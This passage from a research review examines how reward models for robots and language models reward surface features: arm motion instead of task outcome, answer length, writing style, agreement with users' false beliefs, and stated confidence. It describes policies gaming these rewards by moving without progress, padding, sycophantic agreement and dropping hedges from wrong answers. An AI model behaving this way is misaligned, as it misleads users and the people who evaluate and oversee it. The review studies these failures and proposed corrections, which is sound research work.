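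The arm's movement is one such sign, but so are the lid coming off and approaching the table, and the cup tipping over the plate. A reward that tracked only the lid, and not the arm or the bowl, would also have risen. These videos are therefore good evidence that the models miss damage and spills, but weak evidence that they track the arm.

### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues next added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing, where failures tend to be obvious, but didn't help on the hardest tasks. Agreement on tool use and pouring improved, by about 10%, only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of a failed run.

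GVL generated those momentary rewards itself. The researchers had it score pairs of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that matched the human preference, and used the scores for the worse run as the example. The examples therefore contained information about human preferences on the same tasks, so some of the gain may not extend to new tasks.

The improvement suggests that a lack of failed attempts in the training data is part of the problem. It is also consistent with the model tracking the arm, because near misses such as missed grasps would teach a model not to do that.

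Tian and colleagues also consider whether the models lack information, such as touch and force, but note that people judge these runs accurately without feeling either. That answers the objection about touch, but an evaluator in the room may have seen more than the cameras recorded. A model can also fail to detect something plainly visible in a video.

### A closed drawer with full marks

Lee and colleagues took samples from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million successful robot demonstrations, and made synthetic failures from them. They also used RoboArena, which includes natural failures. This gave them 45,072 scored examples for training and a benchmark of 2,831 others, each checked by a person. They tested 22 models on the benchmark and measured how far each model's scores were, on average, from the correct scores on the five-point scale.

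Their own larger model had the lowest error, at 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for reasoning about robots, came eleventh at 0.91. Those rankings date from January 2026, and general models have since caught up. Memmel and colleagues list an error of 0.63 for GPT-5.5 when prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting.

Training on synthetic failures helped mainly on other synthetic failures. Without them, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 across the whole benchmark, which consists mostly of edited demonstrations. On the natural runs from RoboArena, the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign that RoboArena covers too few robots and scenes to teach general judgement. The result also fits the point that cutting a video short or changing its instruction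 never separates the arm's motion from the object's.

They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward, and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy. In simulation, too, accuracy on held-out runs had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's success, whereas Tien and colleagues had found that held-out accuracy predicted success poorly. The two results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues included an untrained model and several half-trained ones, so their accuracies varied widely, while Tien and colleagues mostly compared models that were already very accurate. Lee and colleagues also started from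 a policy that had learned from demonstrations, which makes behaviour as strange as the spinning arm less likely.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for example, scored three runs incorrectly. In the first, the gripper missed the handle and slid to the right, leaving the drawer closed, but the model gave the run 5 out of 5. In the second, the robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it 2. In the third, the robot ended the run still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model gave it 5.

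The result for the closed drawer seems consistent with a reward that follows the arm, since the arm went to the handle and moved away again. The result for the opened drawer fits less well, because an arm that pulled the drawer open completed the whole movement and should have scored highly under such a reward.

Lee and colleagues asked the same model to describe the three videos. It described fingers closing around the handle of the closed drawer and dragging the box backwards. Its description of the opened drawer ended with the gripper "appearing ready to grasp", and it said the monkey was placed on the towel. Each description contained the same error as its video's score, which supports their explanation that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. But the descriptions came from separate prompts, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores. The two explanations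 can also both be true, since a model may invent a grasp because the arm moved as it does in a real one.

### A hand that hides the object

When a reward model has only one camera view, the robot's arm can be the only usable evidence. In block stacking, the robot's hand often hides the block at the critical moment, so the model has to estimate the reward from whatever is still visible. Hiding the food from the simulated feeding reward had a similar effect.

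Tan and colleagues collected 60 real runs for each of three tasks: stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third of the runs succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. Their model classified 83.9% of the runs correctly from a single camera. Using several cameras, including some on the robot's wrists, raised this to 92.8% and cut errors by more than half.

They blame hidden objects for the poor results of two earlier single-camera models, GVL at 37.2% and VLAC at 33.9%. But their own model scored more than twice as high with a single camera, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as their model's training data or method.

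Robo-Dopamine also limits the harm a wrong progress estimate can do. It adds progress to a separate completion reward through potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. When progress was added without this shaping, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robot learned to stop in states that were good enough. But the system counts a task as complete when its own progress estimate reaches 0.95, so an estimate that tracked the arm instead of the object could still reward an unfinished task. This can't have happened often in the experiments, since the trained policies completed eight real tasks 95.2% of the time on average.

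### Mistakes and recoveries

Two projects from October 2026 collected video of real robot mistakes. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, with labels for the exact frames in which something went wrong. The mistakes include dropped objects and empty grasps, in which the hand closes on nothing. The usual frame-order score penalises a model for correctly lowering its progress estimate after a drop, so the researchers instead measured how closely the estimates matched target curves that fall during mistakes.

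The table compares the paper's model, REMORA, which keeps a running visual memory, with an earlier model, SARM. Both models were trained on the same targets.

| Task | Model | Average error (percentage points) | Agreement with target order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcels | REMORA | 1.1 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 1.8 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 3.3 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | SARM | 3.5 | 0.978 |

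These small errors are weak evidence that either model would detect an empty grasp. Mistakes take up about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle recordings and less than 0.1% in the parcel recordings, so a model could miss every one of them and still have a low average error. Only one of the 196 parcel runs in the test set contains a mistake. Every recording also ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a model gives a failed run a high final score.

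Nie and colleagues also used failed runs, and their labelling rules depend on what the robot has achieved, not how it moves. An empty grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot had already held the object, and renewed movement counts as recovery only once the robot regains what it had lost. If a cup slips out of the gripper, training only requires the score after the drop to be lower than the score before it, so nobody has to decide how much progress remains.

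Real robots trained for 30 minutes with their reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 81.7%. Their final model uses a newer vision-language model than Robometer does, which may account for some of the gain. In separate tests that used the same underlying model throughout, combining time labels with these comparisons worked better than either alone. Labels of this kind probably help, but we can't tell from the tests whether the older rewards had been following the arm.

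### Describing a video before scoring it

Memmel and colleagues suspect that models give high scores because the instruction leads them to expect success. In one example, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for *unfolding* it. The model wrote a short program that rewarded the average change in pixels between frames, so a robot could score well by waving its arm. This is only one example, but it is unusually clear because anyone can read the program and see what it rewards.

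D&A is meant to prevent this by splitting the work into three prompts. In the first, the model lists the objects in the scene. In the second, which leaves out the instruction, it describes the robot and those objects at each moment. In the third, it is given the instruction and the description, and says what the finished task would look like and how close each moment comes to it.

The researchers added these steps one at a time, using Gemini 3.7 Flash on a benchmark from the Robometer project. The scores again measure how well the method ranks runs by quality.

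| Version | Ranking of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 0.49 |
| With a stated success criterion | 0.56 |
| With the criterion and a separate description | 0.46 |
| With the criterion, description and list of objects | 0.63 |

Hiding the instruction made the ranking worse unless the model also had a list of objects, because the descriptions left out things that mattered to the task. The improvement may therefore come as much from pointing the model to the objects as from removing the instruction's bias toward success. No version used the list without the separate description, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

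D&A also worked as a reward on a real robot. A policy told to put the fruit in a bowl kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, it succeeded 5% of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for both the cone and the banana, but the robot really had picked up the cone when it earned those scores, so the mistake was about which object it had picked up, not whether it had picked one up.

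The extra steps matter less for stronger models. D&A on GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.63 on RoboReward's benchmark, the same as GPT-5.5 with direct prompting. If inflated scores come partly from a bias toward expecting success, newer models may be less prone to this bias.

### The same arm movement with different outcomes

High scores for failed attempts could mean that the reward follows the arm, but they could also result from invented events, a lack of failures in training or a poor view of the object. A more decisive test would hold the arm's movement fixed and change only the outcome. A robot could replay one recorded pick-and-place movement twice, first with a cup in its usual place and then with the cup shifted a few centimetres, so that the gripper closes on air. If both videos get nearly the same score, the score isn't following the cup. In the converse test, someone could carry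 the cup to its target while the arm stays still.

Equal scores wouldn't reveal the cause, so the test needs further comparisons. If the scores differ once the camera moves closer, the original view didn't show the cup clearly enough for the model. If a motionless arm also scores highly under the same instruction, the model gives high scores by default and the arm's movement has little effect. If the scores differ only after training on real failures, the cause was missing data, but the original model may still have been tracking the arm, since nothing in its data discouraged that.

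No published study appears to have run this test on video reward models with identical movements of a real arm. One pair of videos from Memmel and colleagues comes close. In both, a robot reaches for the enter key on a keyboard, but in one it stops just before pressing the key. Robometer gave the two videos nearly the same score, and direct prompting, GVL and TOPReward scored both highly. RoboReward scored the failure as a success. Only D&A separated them correctly. But the only sign of success is a small change on a computer screen, so poor vision could explain the errors just as well.

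Liang and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests in November 2026 with RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real runs by five kinds of robot. It has separate sets of comparisons for motion that doesn't produce its intended effect, wrong destinations, achievements later lost, and missing camera views. They tested 27 models and methods. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones. But the scores given during a run tracked how far the run had advanced more closely than the actual state of the task, and none of the 27 signalled when the view needed to judge the task was missing.

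This is the best evidence so far that progress rewards respond to something other than the object. It doesn't isolate the arm as the cause, because elapsed time and the robot's movement both advance during a run whether or not the object moves. The failures also come from natural runs, in which the arm rarely takes exactly the same path twice. The result matters most for training that rewards each step, where a policy can earn reward for moving as if doing the task, even without making progress. It matters less for filtering completed runs, which RoboReward's model did well despite being the worst of all at detecting lost progress.

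## Controlled tests of language reward models: length, style and agreement with the user

Matched pairs are easier to write as text than to film with a robot. A tester can make an answer three times as long without changing its conclusion, or keep the answer word for word and change the opinion the user gave before it. Researchers have used such pairs to test whether language reward models respond to an answer's length or to its agreement with the user. They have tested for effects of style with a less controlled method.

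### How much of the reward came from longer answers

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had noticed this by 2020 but mostly blamed the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length, using three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on technical forums decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model was told to write better and worse replies, so no human judged them.

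The researchers grouped answers of nearly equal length and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group. A gain within a group can hardly come from length. The rest of the gain comes from more answers falling into the longer-answer groups after RLHF.

| Dataset | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
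| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the researchers replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on answer length. The formula gives the highest reward at a target length and less for shorter or longer answers. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's language models then compared the new answers with those from before RLHF. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward.

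The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers became so much longer that few groups contained both old and new ones. When the researchers held the policy closer to the original model, the two sets overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already near the length limit, so there was less room to gain by lengthening them. The simulated raters may also have favoured long answers.

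But training for length alone seems to have changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model ruled out repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to make its answers longer.

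### Why length partly deserves reward

A longer answer can include a step, an exception or an example that a shorter one leaves out, so a good reward should show some correlation between length and quality. In the two-feature example, word count corresponds to the arm's travel, useful information to the puck's movement, and padding to waving the arm.

Raters can also make the correlation stronger than it should be. Wang and colleagues note that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. But the human labels in WebGPT favoured length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% of them, compared with 60% of the labels in Stack and 63% in RLCD.

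The reward models relied on length far more than those figures suggest. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores during training to find out why. In most pairs, the two answers kept nearly equal scores, so the model learned little from them. When the scores differed a lot, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the label favoured the shorter one.

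They then balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length vanished, but accuracy on held-out pairs dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, so that reward model had apparently learned mostly length. On Stack, the correlation also vanished, but accuracy was still 61.9%, so the model had learned something else about good answers. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, so balancing the data doesn't guarantee a reward that ignores length.

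Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that length is also correlated with other surface features that carry some information about quality. In one of their experiments, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but overconfident.

### Long correct answers against short wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness by using grade-school maths problems, whose solutions can be lengthened without becoming wrong. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times its length, to an average of 477 words, while keeping the final answer. If length had no influence, a reward model would score the correct solution above the incorrect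 one equally often whether it saw the original or the longer version of the correct solution.

They tested five reward models. Four were recent and ranked at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older language model. In the names below, the final number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect one | Change (percentage points) |
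| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa's result closely resembles that of the arm-tracking reward in the two-way test. When the two solutions had similar lengths, DeBERTa did no better than chance, so correctness had almost no effect on its score. Making the correct solution longer raised its success rate by 34 percentage points.

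The four newer models have a different fault. They rewarded correctness, but they also penalised length so much that wrong answers beat right ones more often when the right ones were long. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the incorrect solution beat the concise correct one 19% of the time and the verbose correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. Some penalty is reasonable, since a school maths problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, but most people would still want a long correct solution to score above a short wrong one.

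The rewriting added content as well as length, because the instruction asked for more explanation and context. The researchers describe checking the solutions before the rewrite but not after it. A model that triples the length of a solution may add a false step, which should lower the score. Such errors could explain part of the drop in the newer models' scores, but not the rise in DeBERTa's.

The newer models don't always penalise length. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of mixed prompts, all five models tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Among 64 answers to the same general-instruction prompt, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the others.

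These two sets of figures come from different prompts and different measures of correlation, so the size of the gap between them can't be interpreted precisely. A likely reason for the gap is that some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. A correlation across many prompts is therefore weak evidence that a reward model favours length. The correlations that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 are stronger evidence because they were measured among answers to the same question.

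### The writing style of particular language models

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length and some features of style that are easy to count: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the marks that put text in bold. An exclamation mark after "Sure" is almost purely a feature of the agent, because removing it doesn't change what the reader learns. Paragraph breaks and bold type are harder to classify, because they can make an answer easier to use.

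Fein and colleagues looked for something broader, which was whether reward models favour answers that read like the output of a particular language model. They took 2,400 prompts from real conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, for a total of 4,800 answers by 24 language models. They then used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to measure style. For each answer y to a prompt x, they calculated how probable model m found the text, as an average log-probability per byte, s_m. They subtracted the median of the same measure over the other nine models:

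$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

For example, if one Qwen model gives an answer a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median of the other models is −0.60, the difference is +0.10, so the text is more typical of that Qwen model than of the rest. Subtracting the median corrects for plain, predictable text being probable under every model. The researchers correlated this difference with each reward model's scores.

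The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, equivalent to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Some individual correlations were much larger. The table shows the largest for each reward model, which was with Qwen2.5-7B for four of the five, beside two others that help to interpret it.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Model it was built on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
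| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.07 | not tested |

DeBERTa's largest correlation was −0.23, with Gemma-2-9B. The strongest in the whole study, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to favour familiar styles from the synthetic answers in their training data. Their figures fit this only partly. The DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so DeBERTa can't have learned to favour Qwen2.5's answers from its training data. None of the reward models built on Llama or Qwen had its highest correlation with the model it was built on. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much weaker model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, had negative correlations throughout.

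Quality is a plausible alternative explanation. A stronger language model may assign higher probabilities to good answers than weaker models do, and a sound reward would then correlate with its preferences. The result held across different types of correlation, normalisations and sets of comparison models, so a calculation error is unlikely, but these checks don't separate style from quality. A better test would be to write one answer in several styles and check that the content stays the same.

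Style, like the colour of a robot's gripper, is a feature of the agent rather than the task object. But a policy can imitate a rewarded style, so rewarding style could change its behaviour. The evidence that reward models respond to style itself is weaker than the evidence that they respond to length.

### Agreement and the user's belief

Length and style depend only on the answer, much as pose depends only on the robot, whereas agreement also depends on what the user believes. A reward that tracks agreement is still like one that tracks the robot's arm, because a policy can agree with the user without giving a correct answer.

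Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how raters' slight preference for agreement could become a stronger tendency to agree in the trained model. They assume that some users hold a false belief and that raters, on balance, favour answers that endorse it. A reward fitted to those ratings will score agreement above correction, and training will make agreement more common. Each step can fail, and there is separate evidence on each.

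### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, for 23 features such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the human choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features captured most of what was predictable.

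Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The model's judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time. The researchers applied this grader to HH-RLHF and two other collections of human preferences: Chatbot Arena, which records votes by users comparing answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries.

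The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement is appropriate, but Chatbot Arena voters also strongly favoured agreeable answers to invalid claims about morals and relationships. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the question favour agreement more because they share the misconception in it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so comparing them can't confirm it.

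Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreeing may be the correct response, but a model trained on that data may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general. As with the arm and the puck, the data can separate agreement from correctness only if they include cases where the user is wrong.

In the argument about amplification, Shapira and colleagues measure whether raters favor agreement "on balance" by taking every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correction, converting the raters' probability of choosing the agreeing answer into log-odds, and averaging the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, this average equals the mean learned reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections. If the formula is only approximately right, agreeing answers still get a higher mean reward when the raters' preference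 for them is large enough to outweigh the error.

A few very bad agreeing answers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, because the learned reward reflects average log-odds rather than the number of wins. Suppose nine of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is very bad and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections.

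### What the learned rewards prefer

Shapira and colleagues measured the difference directly in three open reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. In each prompt, the user asked a factual question and either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first, then compared the two groups' average rewards.

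Replies that corrected the user received a higher average reward than replies that agreed on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

The figure may overstate the preference for agreement itself. The two instructions could produce answers that also differ in length, tone and confidence, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. A reward that tracked only length could therefore score agreement and correction differently. The concern is serious because one of their reward models is built on DeBERTa, like the one that did much better on long solutions in the maths test. Lamparth and colleagues also report a link between length and sycophancy in language models' answers.

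The paper's list of prompts includes a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of its examples asks for the assistant's favourite colour, where there is no false belief to correct. If the 30% to 40% includes many such prompts, some of the measured agreement is harmless.

Fein and colleagues used a more controlled design. They asked multiple-choice questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and kept those where the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user, correct in some versions and incorrect in others, and recorded how often the suggested option scored highest. Since the options were short and fixed, differences in tone and length can explain little of the result.

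| Reward model | Helpful agreement (user is right) | Faulty agreement (user is wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |

A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. DeBERTa followed wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B followed nearly all correct suggestions, but also most wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B was best at distinguishing the two, but it still switched to the user's mistake on about a quarter of the questions it had previously scored correctly.

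Some correct choices are lucky, so the filter doesn't guarantee that a model had reliable information about the answer. A reward model that barely favours the right option can reasonably change its ranking when the user offers an opinion, because users sometimes know the answer. This matters most for a weak model such as DeBERTa.

Following the user also helped when the user was right. On questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had scored wrongly without help, a correct suggestion led it to rank the right option first between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Removing all response to the user's opinion would lose that gain. A simple correction worked fairly well for length, but Fein and colleagues could not find one that reduced faulty agreement without losing benefits of this kind.

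### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

A reward that slightly favours agreement can change behaviour a great deal. Consider a simplified case in which every agreeing answer to a prompt scores g points more than every correction. If the original model agrees with probability p, an ideal RLHF procedure changes that probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta g}}{p\,e^{\beta g} + (1 - p)}$$

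where β is the strength of the optimisation. With p = 30%, g = 1 and β = 2, agreement rises to 76%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If a model writes four answers, there is a 76% chance that at least one agrees, and that one wins.

The result also depends on how often the original model endorses the false belief. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same optimisation raises the rate to just 7%, because there is little agreement to amplify.

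Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so the general condition proved by Shapira and colleagues compares the average of e^(βr) in the two groups, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. For weak optimisation, this means comparing the mean rewards. For strong optimisation, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean reward, and at β = 0.5 it becomes more common. At β = 1 it becomes less common, because the few high-scoring corrections raise the average of e^(βr) for corrections above the average for agreement.

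A reward that favours agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall. The next example assumes equal-sized differences in both directions and β = 2.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Agreement before | Agreement after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward favours agreement by 1 | 35% | 30% | 76% |
| Reward favours correction by 1 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 30% |

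The model now agrees with most of the false beliefs in one group and corrects nearly all of those in the other, but the overall rate stays the same, so a single average would not show the change.

Shapira and colleagues found this pattern when they selected the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where they had measured a reward gap in its favour and less common on the others. The test is partly circular, since they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on one language model's answers carries over to another's. A model trained with RLHF also agreed with users more often over the full set of prompts than the model it started from. This compares only one pair of models, and the training may have changed other things as well.

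In an earlier study, Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results. Optimising answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the same reward model, selecting answers by its scores gave more truthful results. The reward model evidently had some ability to distinguish truthful answers from agreeable ones, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect that ability.

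Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification during training, using a language model as the judge. They took 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The requests did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

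| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasised the value (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the last step, the difference was positive for all 20 values, and the average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. Since only the judge's instructions differed within each pair, this is good evidence that optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement in the reward. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers had picked values likely to produce the effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

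An assistant can be sycophantic without a faulty reward. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 language models, with no further training. To show that the reward is at fault, a tester has to score matched answers with the reward model itself.

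## What the model says about itself: confidence and reports of success

A language model's statements about itself, such as "I'm certain" or "I have issued the refund", are agent features. Unlike length or tone, they can be true or false, so a reward can depend on whether they are true instead of ignoring them.

### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how a reward model scored three ways of answering. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") got an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") −1.86. The plain and hedged averages differ by 5.89, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap that large means the higher-scoring answer is preferred more than 99% of the time. Human raters in preference data also disliked hedging but did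 not favour emphasis.

Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In one study, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and said whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones. A reward that favours plain statements therefore trains the model to drop the words that prompt people to check.

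Those words gave some indication of whether an answer was right. When the researchers asked nine language models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-way multiple-choice questions, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. A reward model that can't determine the answer could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. But a policy trained on that reward learns to drop the hedge from wrong answers too, so the absence of a hedge becomes little evidence that an answer is right.

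### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a matched-pair test of stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line giving a confidence score. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question explained the scale.

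When two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score. This held for both the better answers and the worse ones, although a low score would have been more appropriate for the worse ones. When the researchers gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

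The preference may partly come from unfamiliar input, since preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores. But the trained models' behavior is consistent with the finding. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained with human preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models before that training used more of the scale.

Fein and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with words instead of numbers, on the five reward models they had tested for length and agreement. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A reward model that can do the task should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

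All five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was the hedged one. A small penalty for hedging a correct answer would be fair, because the reader learns less from it, but the penalty should never be large enough to rank a wrong answer first.

### Training confidence to follow quality

One of the two repairs that Leng and colleagues proposed fine-tunes the reward model on the same kind of matched pair. If raters chose an answer, training raises the reward of its high-confidence copy above that of its low-confidence copy. If they rejected the answer, training does the reverse. In tests on rejected answers, the repaired model gave higher rewards to low confidence. When answers had no confidence scores, it distinguished chosen from rejected ones about as well as before.

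The other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The system removes the confidence score from the answer and computes the reward r̂ for what remains. It then compares r̂ with r̄, a running average of recent rewards, and uses the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 0. An answer with r̂ = 1 receives a reward of 1.8 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. With r̂ = −1, the rewards are −1.8 and −0.2. Higher confidence now raises the reward when the answer is better than average and lowers it when the answer is worse.

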